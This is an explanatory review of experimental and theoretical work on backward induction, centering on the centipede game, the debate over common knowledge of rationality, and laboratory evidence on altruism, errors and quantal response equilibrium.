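# Do People Reason Backward? Experimental Evidence on Backward Induction in Sequential Games

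## What is backward induction, and what must be true for people to play by it?

Backward induction is a method for solving games in which players move one after another and can see every earlier move. The solver first works out what the last player would do at each possible final decision, then what the player before would do given those choices, and so on back to the opening move. Economists use the method to analyse bargaining, a monopolist's threats against new competitors, and many other situations in which people act in sequence and try to anticipate one another.

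Since about 1990, researchers have run many experiments to test whether people reason this way. Untrained people usually depart from the backward-induction answer, and when they do work backward, they seldom get further than a few steps. It is harder to establish why they depart from it. They may fail to follow the reasoning, or they may follow it and have a good reason to do something else. Distinguishing these explanations requires some vocabulary and one game worked through to the end.

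### Trees, strategies and empty threats

A game tree is a diagram of every possible sequence of moves. Each point at which one player must choose is a node, and each ending shows the payoffs, the amounts the players receive there. A subgame starts at one node and contains everything that can follow it. A strategy is one player's plan for every node at which that player could have to move, including nodes that the plan's own earlier choices make unreachable. Much of the dispute over backward induction concerns the requirement that a strategy cover these unreachable nodes.

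A set of strategies, one per player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player could gain by switching while the others keep to theirs. Such an equilibrium can depend on a threat that a player would have no reason to carry out, as in an example from *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981). Player 1 can end the game and collect *x* dollars, or let player 2 decide. Player 2 then chooses between nothing for both and an outcome worth a million dollars to player 1 and one dollar to herself. Suppose she plans to choose nothing for both. Player 1's best reply is to end the game for any positive *x*, and since player 2 then never moves, she can't gain by changing her plan. The two strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, even though player 2 would give up a dollar by following her plan if she did get to move.

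A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Reinhard Selten introduced the concept in 1965. According to Kamiński (2017), Thomas Schelling's notion of an "incredible threat" had proved hard to formalize, and Selten's definition excluded such threats along with other unreasonable equilibria. In the million-dollar example, player 2 prefers one dollar to nothing once the decision is hers, so player 1 should hand her the decision whenever *x* is below a million. Backward induction is the procedure that finds these equilibria. One solves the last nodes, replaces them with the resulting payoffs, and repeats until the first node is solved. If all players see all moves and no player is indifferent between any two endings, the procedure gives exactly one equilibrium.

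### The four-move centipede

The centipede game, which has been the hardest case for backward induction, also comes from Rosenthal's article. Two players take turns either taking the larger share of the money, which ends the game, or passing. *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (Engineering & Science, 1994) gives the payoffs for a four-move version that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey of Caltech used in experiments. Two pots start at 40 cents and 10 cents. The first mover can take the larger pot and leave the smaller one to the second mover, or pass. Each pass doubles both pots and gives the other player the choice. If both players pass every time, the game ends after the fourth pass with $6.40 for the first mover and $1.60 for the second.

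The table lists the nodes in the order in which backward induction solves them.

| Node | Who chooses | Payoffs from taking (first mover / second mover) | What the chooser gets by passing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Second mover | $0.80 / $3.20 | $1.60 | Take |
| 3 | First mover | $1.60 / $0.40 | $0.80 | Take |
| 2 | Second mover | $0.20 / $0.80 | $0.40 | Take |
| 1 | First mover | $0.40 / $0.10 | $0.20 | Take |

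At node 4 the second mover takes, because taking earns $3.20 and passing earns $1.60. The first mover would therefore get only 80 cents by passing at node 3, and so takes $1.60 there. This means the second mover would get 40 cents by passing at node 2, and so takes 80 cents. The first mover would then get 20 cents by passing at node 1, and so takes 40 cents. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium both players plan to take at every node, and the game ends immediately. Together they earn 50 cents, but if both had passed at every node they would have earned $8.00, with each player getting sixteen times as much.

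### What the prediction requires

For two people to play this way, four things have to be true. Each must be able to do the calculation, and each must care only about their own money. Each must expect the other to calculate and care in the same way, and to expect the same in return. And each must keep expecting this even after a pass, which the expectation had ruled out.

The calculation here takes only four comparisons of two numbers each, though it grows quickly in longer games. The assumption that players care only about their own money is stronger than it looks. By passing at node 4, the second mover gives up $1.60 and raises the first mover's payoff by $5.60. A second mover who values a dollar for the other player at more than about 29 cents of her own is therefore right to pass. Nobody moves after node 4, so her beliefs about the other player don't matter there.

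At the earlier nodes, a player's choice depends mainly on what she believes her opponent will do next. Let *p* be the first mover's estimate of the probability that the second mover will pass at node 2. A first mover who passes at node 1 and plans to take at node 3 expects 0.20(1 − *p*) + 1.60*p* dollars, which exceeds the sure 40 cents when *p* is greater than 1/7. Because the pots double each time, the same threshold applies at nodes 2 and 3. A player who is entirely selfish and calculates without error should therefore pass if she thinks more than one opponent in seven will pass after her.

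Rosenthal doubted that people would be confident enough in a stranger to stay below that threshold. He asked acquaintances how large *x* would have to be before they would end the million-dollar game at once, and told them that player 2 was a very sensible person who would remain anonymous. They always named an amount below a million, so they were not certain that even a sensible stranger would follow self-interest. These were conversations, not an experiment, but they led him to propose that players should still work backward through the tree, using probabilities instead of certainties about later moves.

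His illustration uses a longer centipede. The chance that a player picks the better of two options is 0.5 plus 0.4 times the difference in payoff between them, up to a maximum of 1. At the last node, taking is worth one unit more than passing, so the player there passes with probability 0.10. The player before expects 7.3 units from passing and 8 from taking, a smaller difference, so the probability of passing rises to 0.22. One node earlier it is about 0.36, and it reaches 1 before the calculation gets to the first node. Every player in this example reasons backward, and the early players pass because they allow for some chance that later players will pass too.

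Rosenthal listed several reasons for such doubt. Later players may make mistakes or decide that fully analyzing the tree is not worth the time and effort. The real situation may contain uncertainties that a player cannot model and instead accounts for by intuition. The other players may also have a different view of what is rational.

Backward induction also requires several layers of confidence in other players' rationality. Ben-Porath (1992), in *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backward Induction in Perfect Information Games*, describes these layers for a four-move centipede game. The second mover takes at node 4 if she is rational, meaning that she picks the best action given her beliefs. The first mover takes at node 3 if he is rational and believes that the second mover is. Each earlier node adds a layer, so to take at node 1, the first mover must believe that the second mover believes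 that the first mover believes that the second mover is rational.

A break high up in this chain is enough to keep the game going. Brandenburger (2001), in *The Power of Paradox*, constructs a case in a three-move centipede in which Ann moves first and third and Bob second. Ann plans to pass and then take, for a payoff of 4. She expects Bob to pass because she thinks he gives her an even chance of passing again, which would make his own pass worth 4.5 on average against 4 for taking. Both players are rational and each believes that the other is. Ann merely thinks that Bob has doubts about her, and she tries to exploit them. (In the example she is wrong, and Bob takes.)

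### What to believe after a surprising pass

Now suppose the players have no such doubts. Each is rational, each knows that the other is, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Game theorists call this common knowledge of rationality. Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that it leads to the backward-induction outcome in every game of perfect information, meaning every game in which players see all earlier moves. Capretta proved the theorem again in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*, using Coq, a program that checks each logical step. The derivation is sound, and the dispute is over its assumptions.

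Under backward induction, the second mover should take at node 2 because the first mover would take at node 3. But a first mover who reasoned this way would have taken at node 1 instead of passing, so it is unclear why the second mover should still trust reasoning that the pass has contradicted. Binmore (1987) was among the first to press this point, in *Modeling Rational Players*. In *Rationality in Extensive-Form Games*, Reny (1992) imagined a book called "Theory of Games" that any player could consult for the rational move, and asked whether it could ever recommend anything except backward induction. In *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games* (1995), he argued that rationality cannot remain common belief throughout every possible play of a game, and that departing from subgame-perfect play can be rational even if everyone starts out with that belief.

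Ben-Porath offers three explanations of the first mover's pass, which can be applied to the dollar game. The first mover may be choosing at random, in which case passing at node 2 earns the second mover $1.80 on average, compared with 80 cents for taking. He may be rational but believe that she chooses at random, in which case he will pass again at node 3 and she can collect $3.20 at node 4. Or he may be bluffing, in which case he expects her to blame the pass on randomness and will take at node 3. She has a reason to take at once only if he is bluffing, and she cannot tell from the game which explanation is right.

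If it is unclear what the second mover will do, a pass at node 1 may be reasonable too. Ben-Porath proves that some passing is consistent with common certainty of rationality at the start of the game, where certainty means belief with probability 1; the version published in 1997 has the same result. In the four-move game, play may then end at node 1, 2 or 3, but it cannot reach node 4. He also finds that backward induction is restored if the players are certain, and certain of one another's certainty, that every move carries a small chance of a slip of the hand. The second mover can then attribute the surprising pass to a slip and still believe that the first mover is rational.

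Aumann considers the objection from surprise unsound, and *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann, 1998) offers a proof that avoids it. His 1995 theorem assumed common knowledge that players would choose rationally at every node, including nodes they know play will not reach. For the centipede, he needs this assumption only at nodes that play reaches. Suppose play could get as far as node 3 and no further. At node 2, the second mover would then know that passing brings her 40 cents and taking brings her 80. If she is rational, she would not pass, so play could not reach node 3. The same argument eliminates every node after the first.

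In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, Binmore accepts that arguments of this type are valid but thinks they leave out the beliefs that matter, those about what would happen after a pass. A player uses these beliefs to judge whether to take, so in Binmore's view an argument that concludes "take" without them cannot explain why taking is wise. If the first mover thought the second mover was likely enough to pass too, taking would be a mistake.

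Later work has narrowed the disagreement. Robert Stalnaker had proved that common knowledge of rationality does not imply backward induction, which seemed to contradict Aumann. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, traces the conflict to two readings of the phrase "if the player were to reach this node" and builds a model in which both theorems are true. Balkenborg and Winter, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, show that Aumann's framework requires each player to know only that the players are rational at later nodes, not at earlier ones. In the centipede game, this means trusting that the other player's next move will be rational, even if the last one did not seem so. Binmore himself later argued, in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011), that Aumann's claim holds under a particular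 reinterpretation of "knowledge".

The two camps disagree less about what to expect in an experiment than their exchanges suggest. Both accept that a capable, selfish player may pass when there is no common knowledge of rationality, and students who have never met are unlikely to have it. Aumann called it "an ideal condition that is rarely met in practice", in a passage that Brandenburger quotes, and compared it to an ideal gas.

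### Three causes of a pass

In the laboratory, most people pass at their first move. They may do so because of their preferences, their beliefs or limits on their reasoning. A player may be altruistic, care about fairness or be reluctant to leave money unclaimed. He may also believe that the other player could be generous, miscalculate or misread a pass. Or he may not look far enough ahead, or may look ahead and make a mistake. Limits on one player's reasoning can also affect another's beliefs, since someone who reasons flawlessly but expects errors from others has reason to pass.

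Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, conclude from a similar list that the centipede is ill-suited to testing backward induction, because researchers cannot tell which cause produced a pass. Takes are ambiguous too, since a first mover who simply distrusts the other player will take the 40 cents without considering nodes 3 and 4, and this is also the equilibrium choice. Passing at node 4 is a little more informative, because beliefs about the other player cannot explain it, but generosity still can. To show that reasoning has failed, an experiment has to remove the other two causes, so that a player gains nothing by being kind and her best move does not depend on what she expects of her opponent. Levitt and colleagues therefore turned to race games, in which the winner takes everything and a player in a winning position can force the win against any opponent.

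## What do people do in the centipede game?

McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) ran the first laboratory test of the centipede game in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*. They picked a game in which they expected equilibrium predictions to do badly, so their results show how far people can stray from backward induction but not how far they stray in sequential games generally.

### How far play goes

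The subjects were 138 undergraduates from Caltech and Pasadena City College, in seven sessions. Each was a first mover or a second mover for the whole session and met every player in the other role exactly once, so nobody could use what they had learned about an opponent against them later. Some sessions played the four-move game with starting pots of 40 and 10 cents. Others played a six-move game or a version with larger payoffs. Subjects played for real money. A first mover who took at once in ten of the 40-cent games would have earned $7.00, including $3.00 for showing up, while one subject left with $75.00 after less than an hour.

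Very few people played the equilibrium. According to EconPort's *The Centipede Game*, a teaching page on the experiment, the first mover took immediately in 7% of four-move games, 1% of six-move games and 15% of games with larger payoffs. Most games ended after one or two passes. Players became more likely to take as a game went on, but even in the six-move and high-payoff versions, 10% to 20% of games lasted to the end. Only one of the 138 subjects took at every opportunity. Nine never took, even at the last node, where passing can only cost the player money.

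It is less clear whether the subjects were moving towards the equilibrium. Engineering & Science reports that later games in a session tended to end sooner, because players who had lost out by passing took earlier the next time. But Nagel and Tang (1998), in *Experimental Results on the Centipede Game in Normal Form*, plotted each six-move session separately and found no significant downward movement in any. They suspect the trend appears only when one pools the sessions.

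Cox and James (2015), in *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment*, repeated the experiment with the original design, including ten rounds against changing, anonymous opponents. Play moved towards immediate taking somewhat faster than in 1992. The basic result is therefore not limited to the first group of students, but the speed at which passing declines can vary.

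Nagel and Tang gave their subjects much more practice. At the University of Bonn, five groups of twelve played a twelve-node game 100 times. A computer randomly paired first and second movers in each round. Both players chose in advance the node at which they would take, or chose never to take, and whichever choice came earlier in the game determined the payoffs. Choosing in advance can change how people play, a problem that Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) study in six centipede games. Each pass raised the total payoff by about 40%, and the taker received about 80% of the total. The table shows the share of all choices that fell on each of a player's six opportunities to take.

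| Role | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mover | 0.5% | 1.6% | 5.4% | 26.1% | 33.1% | 22.5% | 10.8% |
| Second mover | 0.9% | 1.7% | 11.3% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

People rarely planned to take at either of their first two opportunities, even though passing was riskier here than in the Caltech game because the pot grew more slowly. To gain from passing, a selfish player needed a chance of between 33% and 40% that the opponent would pass next, compared with one in seven in the Caltech game. Play did not come close to the equilibrium over a hundred rounds. The stopping points drifted down slightly in one session and showed no clear trend in the other four. Some tacit cooperation may have helped to keep play going, because there were only six players on each side and the same people met many times without knowing it. Nagel and Tang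 doubt that this explains everything, since individual sessions in which opponents never met twice show no clear decline either.

### How a few altruists could keep everyone passing

McKelvey and Palfrey explained their results with a model that does not assume people are unable to reason backward. A small share of players are altruists, who always pass. The rest are selfish and know that altruists exist, but cannot tell who they are. All players sometimes make mistakes, such as pressing the wrong key or forgetting whose turn it is.

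The model depends on how little a player risks by passing compared with what they could gain. Because the pots double with each pass, a selfish player gains on average by passing whenever the chance that the opponent will pass next exceeds 1/7, or about 14%.

Suppose that 5% of players are altruists and that no one makes mistakes. Five percent is below the threshold, so altruists alone do not make passing worthwhile. But selfish players can make up the difference by imitating altruists, and we can use backward induction to work out how often they will do so in the four-move game.

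A selfish second mover takes at node 4, so only an altruist passes. At node 3, a selfish first mover should therefore pass only if he thinks there is at least a 1/7 chance that he is facing an altruist. His estimate starts at 5%, but a pass at node 2 raises it, because altruists always pass there and selfish players only sometimes do. It rises to exactly 1/7 if second movers overall pass 35% of the time at node 2, since 5% is one-seventh of 35%. That requires about a third of the selfish second movers to pass along with the altruists.

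The 35% is the only rate at which selfish second movers have no reason to change what they do at node 2. If they passed less often, a pass there would be such strong evidence of altruism that every first mover would pass at node 3, and then all selfish second movers would want to pass at node 2. If they passed more often, the evidence would be too weak, so selfish first movers would take at node 3 and selfish second movers would do better to take at node 2. At 35%, first movers as a group pass at node 3 exactly one time in seven, which makes a selfish second mover indifferent between taking and passing at node 2.

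At node 1, a first mover faces a 35% chance that the second mover will pass, well above the 14% he needs for passing to have the higher expected payoff. Every selfish first mover therefore passes, expecting about 69 cents instead of a sure 40. The same argument works for any share of altruists above 1/49, about 2%. All the selfish players in this calculation reason backward correctly and care only about money.

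Without mistakes, however, the model fits only roughly. With 5% altruists, it predicts that no games end at node 1, about 65% end at node 2 and 30% at node 3, and only 5% reach node 4. It correctly predicts that most games end after one or two passes, but in the experiment 7% of first movers took at once, and more games reached the last node than it predicts. Including mistakes helps with both problems, and when McKelvey and Palfrey did so, the model's predictions matched the games closely.

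Nagel and Tang report that McKelvey and Palfrey estimated the share of altruists at 5%. The estimate is low partly because McKelvey and Palfrey's model attributes some of the passing at the last node to mistakes, and passing by accident looks the same as passing out of kindness. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a little altruism would be enough to produce this behavior more than it supports any particular estimate of how much there is. McKelvey, Palfrey and Mark Fey soon tested the idea more directly in a game where passing creates no extra money to give away.

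### What players do after a bad round

The model also implies that someone who knows the share of altruists and the rate of mistakes has little reason to change her plan from one game to the next because of a single opponent. But McKelvey and Palfrey noticed that many subjects did change, sometimes taking early in one game and late in the next. They wrote that some of this behavior was impossible to rationalize, even if players believed some opponents were altruists and updated their beliefs between games.

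Nagel and Tang compared how players changed their plans after rounds in which they stopped first, and so took the larger share, with how they changed them after rounds in which the opponent stopped first. Among first movers who had planned to stop at node 9, 62% kept the same plan after stopping first, 29% switched to a later node and 9% to an earlier one. After the opponent stopped first, 48% kept the same plan, 13% switched to a later node and 38% to an earlier one. Across the whole game, players were about three times as likely to switch to an earlier node after the opponent stopped first as after they stopped first themselves, and all 60 subjects showed this tendency.

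Players could produce this pattern without reasoning about the end of the tree if they simply adjusted their play toward what would have earned them more in the last round. A player whose opponent took first learns that she would have earned more by taking one node before the opponent did. A player who took first knows only that taking sooner would have earned less and that waiting might have earned more. This rule need not lead players to the equilibrium, because each successful take encourages the taker to wait longer next time.

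Nagel and Tang conclude that their data cast doubt on the altruist model. The sharp reactions count against its assumption that everyone knows the share of altruists from the start. They are weaker evidence against altruism itself, since players unsure of that share could also become more hopeful after seeing an opponent pass and more cautious after losing out. Some subjects behaved much like the model's altruists. Most of the second movers' choices never to take came from two of the thirty, one of whom settled on that plan after round 12 and the other after round 44, and both kept to it.

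### What happens when generosity costs more

If altruism keeps the game going, play should end sooner when altruism costs more. After replicating the original game, Cox and James changed it one feature at a time. Play ended sooner when they reduced the non-taker's payoff to zero, and also when they raised the stakes. Giving players ten seconds to move before a default applied had at most a subtle effect, and replacing the tree on the screen with a clock made almost no difference.

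The effect of the zero payoff is what the altruist model would predict, but it does not show which part of the model is responsible. In the original game, a player who passes and sees the opponent take at the next node gives up about 29 cents for every dollar the opponent gains. If the taker's amounts stay the same and the non-taker gets nothing, that loss rises to 50 cents, which should leave fewer people willing to accept it. But selfish players also have less reason to pass, because passing is now worthwhile for them only if the opponent has at least a 1/4 chance of passing, up from 1/7.

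Raising every payoff by the same proportion does not change how much a generous player gives up relative to what the other player gains, or the selfish player's threshold for passing, so neither can explain the effect of higher stakes. People may be less generous with larger sums, or less willing to gamble with them. They may also think harder or make fewer mistakes.

Healy (2024) addressed the problem in *Epistemic Experiments* by asking players what they wanted and what they expected. Subjects at Ohio State University played a six-node centipede game four times against different opponents. In the last two games, they also valued each possible ending by stating what chance of both players getting $20, rather than both getting nothing, they would find equally good. A subject who would rather see the opponent take the money at the next node than take it now would report a higher value for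 the ending in which the opponent takes. At each node that play reached, subjects also estimated how likely the opponent was to take later. Healy paid them for one randomly drawn decision, under rules that made honest answers the most profitable.

Payoffs differed between groups. In the low-cost game, the first mover could take $12 and leave the other player $9, while the second mover could take $15 at the next node and leave $11. In the winner-take-all game, the taker received $15 or more and the other player $1. The medium-cost game comes from the *Online Appendix to Accompany Epistemic Experiments*. The table's fourth column shows how often a subject's own valuations made passing the best choice over a stretch of three nodes, whatever the opponent did.

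| Game | Price of giving the opponent $1 | Chance of a pass that a selfish player needs | Passing best regardless | Endings in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost | 17 cents | 17% | 44% | None at nodes 1–3; most often a take at node 6 |
| Medium-cost | 25 cents | 25% | Over 40% | Almost none early; most often a take at node 4 |
| High-cost | 67 cents | 67% | 9% | Over two-thirds at nodes 1–2 |
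| Winner-take-all | 78 cents to $1 | 78% to 85% | 9% | 68% at node 1; none after node 3 |

The equilibrium that almost nobody played at Caltech was the most common outcome when generosity was expensive. In the winner-take-all game, 68% of first movers took at once even in the first round, so practice doesn't explain the result. It would also be hard to explain if people were unable to reason back through six nodes, because this tree is as long as the one in which most players passed until the end. But early taking doesn't prove that they did reason back that far, since distrust of the opponent would produce it too.

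### Were the passers reasoning correctly?

In the low-cost game, most players who passed were making the best choice given their own preferences and beliefs. Subjects whose valuations favored passing regardless did pass in 90% of cases. Such valuations occurred 44% of the time, so a player could expect a pass at least 39% of the time from generosity alone, far more than the 17% a selfish player needed to make passing worthwhile. More than half of the other players put the chance of a pass above 39%. Healy could check 244 passes over three-node stretches, and 211 of them were best choices in this sense.

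In McKelvey and Palfrey's account, 5% of players are altruists, and passing is worthwhile only if selfish players imitate them. But Healy's low-cost game has so many generous players that imitation is unnecessary. A selfish player can pass because the opponent will probably pass too, and then take the larger pot. Healy prefers this simpler explanation. He cites two studies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. The results of both went against the imitation theory.

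The two estimates of altruism are far apart, but they measure different things. McKelvey and Palfrey's 5% are altruists who always pass, while Healy's 44% refers to a preference over the next few moves. Even so, in the low-cost game 30% of his subjects reported valuations that made passing to the end their best plan whatever the opponent did. A more important difference is the size of the sacrifice. A second mover who passes at the last node gives up $1 out of $25 in the low-cost game and half of her $3.20 in the Caltech game. People may readily make the first sacrifice and refuse the second, so Healy's percentages cannot simply replace the 5%.

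The link between generosity and belief is also less secure than the match between the two rates suggests. When Healy asked subjects to guess their opponent's valuations, selfish players guessed selfish ones in 78% of cases. They may still have thought altruism fairly likely, since he recorded only their best guess. He therefore checked whether first movers near the end of the game who expected a pass also expected the opponent to act rationally. They should if they had an altruist in mind, but not if they were counting on a mistake. The correlation between expecting a pass and expecting rationality was positive, at 0.41, but there were too few observations to rule out chance.

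Fewer people passed in the other games, where generosity cost more, and their passes were harder to justify. Only 23 of 54 passes in the high-cost game and 8 of 36 in the winner-take-all game were the best choice given the passer's own answers. Healy suspects that a few subjects in every group answered or played carelessly, and that they stand out when most others have already taken. Whatever the cause, these passes are better evidence of error than the far more numerous passes in the low-cost game.

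Asking so many questions might have changed how people played, so Healy reran the low-cost and winner-take-all games with new subjects and no questions. The games ended at about the same nodes as before.

Healy's data also bear on the theorists' dispute about what to believe after a surprising pass. The dispute concerns a second mover who is confident that the first mover is rational and will take, but then sees him pass. No player in the low-cost game fit this description, because nobody held both beliefs strongly. A few players in the winner-take-all game did, and after the pass they thought the first mover at least as likely to be rational as before. These cases are too few to show how people revise their beliefs, but their rarity suggests that the situation theorists debate seldom arises among students in a laboratory, where those who see a pass have usually thought it likely, and those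 who expect a take usually have the chance to take first.

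## Do people still pass when passing cannot enlarge the total?

In every centipede game described so far, each pass added money to the total, so players could always have passed out of kindness or because they expected kindness from the other player. Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey (1996), in *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, fixed the total at $3.20, split evenly at the start. Each pass moves a quarter of the smaller share to the larger one, and whoever takes gets the larger share.

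The table gives the payoffs in the six-move version. Its last column shows how likely the opponent must be to pass next for a selfish player to gain by passing now and planning to take on their next turn.

| Node | Who chooses | Taker gets | Other player gets | Chance of a pass that a selfish player needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First mover | $1.60 | $1.60 | 36% |
| 2 | Second mover | $2.00 | $1.20 | 68% |
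| 3 | First mover | $2.30 | $0.90 | 81% |
| 4 | Second mover | $2.52 | $0.68 | 87% |
| 5 | First mover | $2.69 | $0.51 | 91% |
| 6 | Second mover | $2.82 | $0.38 | Passing never pays |

If both players pass every time, the first mover ends with $2.92 and the second with 28 cents. A ten-move version continues in the same way until the shares are $3.11 and 9 cents.

Backward induction again implies that both players should take at every node, but here the other motives give them little reason to pass. Someone who cares about fairness should take at node 1, because no other ending is equal. Someone who wants the largest total gains nothing by passing, because the total never changes. A generous first mover who passes and sees the opponent take gives up 40 cents so that the opponent can gain 40 cents. Each dollar the opponent gains therefore costs her a dollar, compared with 29 cents in the original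 game. Only a person who values a stranger's money at least as highly as her own would pay that, so altruists of the kind McKelvey and Palfrey had assumed should be very rare here, leaving selfish players with nobody to imitate.

One preference could still explain passing when the total is fixed. A first mover who enjoys a gamble, or would rather come out ahead than split the money equally, may risk 40 cents for the chance to gain 70.

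### How far play went

Fey and his coauthors ran nine sessions with students from Caltech, Pasadena City College and the University of Iowa. Engineering & Science reported that more than half of the games still went past the first move. Players then became much more likely to take at each successive node, and all the games ended early. Caltech students took so early that few of their games reached the later nodes. Players also passed less often as a session went on.

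In *Level-k Analysis of Experimental Centipede Games*, Kawagoe and Takizawa (2010) list where each game ended in the first round, before anyone had experience. They also ran six-move games of both kinds at two Japanese universities, where an equal split gave each player 1,600 yen. The table shows how many games ended at each node.

| First-round games | Total | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
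| Growing pot, six moves (1992 experiment) | 29 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 23 |
| Constant sum, six moves (Fey and coauthors) | 29 | 8 | 16 | 3 | 2 |
| Constant sum, ten moves (Fey and coauthors) | 59 | 22 | 10 | 20 | 7 |
| Growing pot, six moves (Japan) | 44 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 41 |
| Constant sum, six moves (Japan) | 44 | 15 | 19 | 7 | 3 |

Most of the passing in the growing-pot game disappears when the total stops growing. The drop doesn't show how much of the passing came from generosity, because selfish players also need a higher chance of a pass in return, at least 36% instead of 14%. Even so, about two-thirds of first movers in both countries passed. Kawagoe and Takizawa also cite an experiment by Bornstein and colleagues (2004) in which neither individuals nor groups of three often took at the first node of a constant-sum game.

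By a rough estimate from the counts, passing at node 1 was profitable in the ten-move game, slightly unprofitable in the American six-move game and nearly neutral in Japan. In the ten-move game, 27 of the 37 second movers who got a turn passed, so a first mover who passed and planned to take at node 3 could expect about $2.00, well above the $1.60 from taking at node 1. In the American six-move game, only 5 of 21 second movers passed, and the same plan was worth $1.46. In Japan it was worth 1,579 yen, compared with a certain 1,600 yen from taking at node 1.

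Second movers who passed did much worse. To break even, they needed a 68% chance that the first mover would pass again, and in the American games only 9 of 32 first movers did. Passing at node 2 was worth about $1.36 on average, and taking was worth $2.00. Neither generosity nor an accurate view of the opponent explains this choice very well. These players either reasoned badly or badly misjudged their opponents, and first movers in the ten-move game profited from it.

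### Small errors that spread backward

Fey and his coauthors compared two classes of model. The first assumes that everyone means to take at every node ("Always Take") but sometimes departs from that plan. If the departures were slips that were equally likely at every node, the share of players who take would be the same throughout. That share rose steeply, so a constant rate of slips can't be the whole explanation. One of the models they tested in this class also allowed for learning.

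The second class is quantal response equilibrium, in which players make mistakes, make costly ones less often, and allow for the mistakes of others. The idea comes from psychology. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace it to experiments in which people judged which of two lights or sounds was stronger. Their answers were close to random when the difference was small and became reliable as it grew. Quantal response treats a difference in expected payoff in the same way. For a choice between taking and passing, the usual formula, called the logit, is

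probability of taking = 1 / (1 + e^(−*λd*))

where *d* is the expected payoff from taking minus the expected payoff from passing, and *λ* is the player's precision. At a precision of zero, every choice is a coin toss. As precision rises, the player comes ever closer to always choosing the better option. At a precision of 1 per dollar, an advantage of 10 cents makes a player choose the better option 52% of the time, and an advantage of $1.60 raises this to 83%.

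It is an equilibrium because players' beliefs about one another must match the probabilities that the formula produces. In a sequential game, one can find these probabilities by working backward, as in Rosenthal's illustration of the long centipede, but using a smooth curve instead of his straight line. The table shows this calculation for the original four-move game at a precision of 1 per dollar.

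| Node | Payoff from taking | Expected payoff from passing | Probability of taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $3.20 | $1.60 | 0.83 |
| 3 | $1.60 | $1.74 | 0.46 |
| 2 | $0.80 | $1.75 | 0.28 |
| 1 | $0.40 | $1.27 | 0.30 |

At node 4, the second mover gets $1.60 more by taking than by passing, so she takes with probability 0.832 and passes by mistake with probability 0.168. A first mover who passes at node 3 therefore gets 80 cents if she takes and $6.40 if she passes, for an average of $1.74. That is 14 cents more than he would get by taking, so he passes slightly more than half the time.

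At node 2, the second mover has a 46% chance of getting 40 cents if she passes. Otherwise she reaches node 4, where she can expect $2.93 after allowing for her own possible mistake. Passing is worth $1.75 to her, compared with 80 cents from taking. At node 1, the first mover can expect $1.27 from passing and 40 cents from taking. An error that occurs one time in six at the end of the game makes passing the better choice at every earlier node, although nobody is generous and everyone knows how often the others err.

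The effect also occurs at lower error rates. At a precision of 1.70, the second mover passes at node 4 only 6% of the time, too rarely to make passing worthwhile at node 3. But passing at node 3 loses so little that first movers still do it 32% of the time by mistake. Passing at node 2 is therefore still the better choice for second movers, who need only a 14% chance that the first mover will pass at node 3.

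By the same logic, players have much less reason to pass in the constant-sum game. Passing at node 1 is worthwhile only if the other player is at least 36% likely to pass next, and the required chance rises at each node while the loss from a wrong guess grows. Mistakes should therefore become rarer as the game continues, and they did. Fey and his coauthors found that one specification of quantal response fitted their data best and accounted for all the main features. According to Kawagoe and Takizawa, it did better than the learning model in eight of the nine sessions.

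### Do the original results still need altruists?

Palfrey told Engineering & Science that errors and differences in skill could explain both experiments without any altruists. Later estimates for the original game are less favorable to that view. The next table uses corrected figures from McKelvey and Palfrey's 2015 erratum to compare the observed rates of taking with the predictions of two fitted models. One model includes only errors, with a precision of 1.70. The other also includes players who always pass, who make up about 4% of the total.

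| Node | Observed | Errors only | Errors and altruists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 25% | 9% |
| 2 | 38% | 32% | 31% |
| 3 | 64% | 68% | 78% |
| 4 | 75% | 94% | 94% |

The model with errors alone predicts far too much taking at node 1. Taking is the mistake there, but it costs players little because the sums are small, so the model predicts that many will do it. The overprediction is worse in the six-move game, where the model predicts that 24% of first movers will take at once and fewer than 1% did. Adding a small share of altruists makes passing more attractive and allows a higher estimated precision, which lowers the prediction to 3%.

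When Kawagoe and Takizawa included altruists in a quantal response model of the first-round results from the constant-sum game, the fit improved slightly for the six-move version and hardly at all for the ten-move version. The constant-sum experiment thus shows that altruism isn't necessary for people to pass, but it doesn't rule out altruism in the original experiment, where it cost players much less money and where some still seems necessary to explain the data.

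### Could quantal response fit anything?

A good fit supports a model only if the model could have fitted badly. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, quote Fey and his coauthors' claim that their results "lend strong support" to the model as typical of what researchers conclude from a good fit. They prove that quantal response equilibrium in its general form can reproduce any pattern of behavior in any game where players choose their strategies at the same time, as long as every strategy has some chance of being chosen.

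The proof relies on another way to describe the errors. Each player adds a random disturbance to the payoff from every action and then picks the action with the highest sum. The disturbances must average zero, but the general theory doesn't require them to follow the same distribution for every action. Suppose one action pays $1 and another pays $2. The disturbance to the better action is always zero, while the disturbance to the worse one is +$2 nine times in ten and −$18 otherwise, which averages zero. The player picks the worse action 90% of the time, and other numbers would produce any other percentage. Haile and colleagues show that any percentage is also possible if the disturbances share one distribution but depend on each other.

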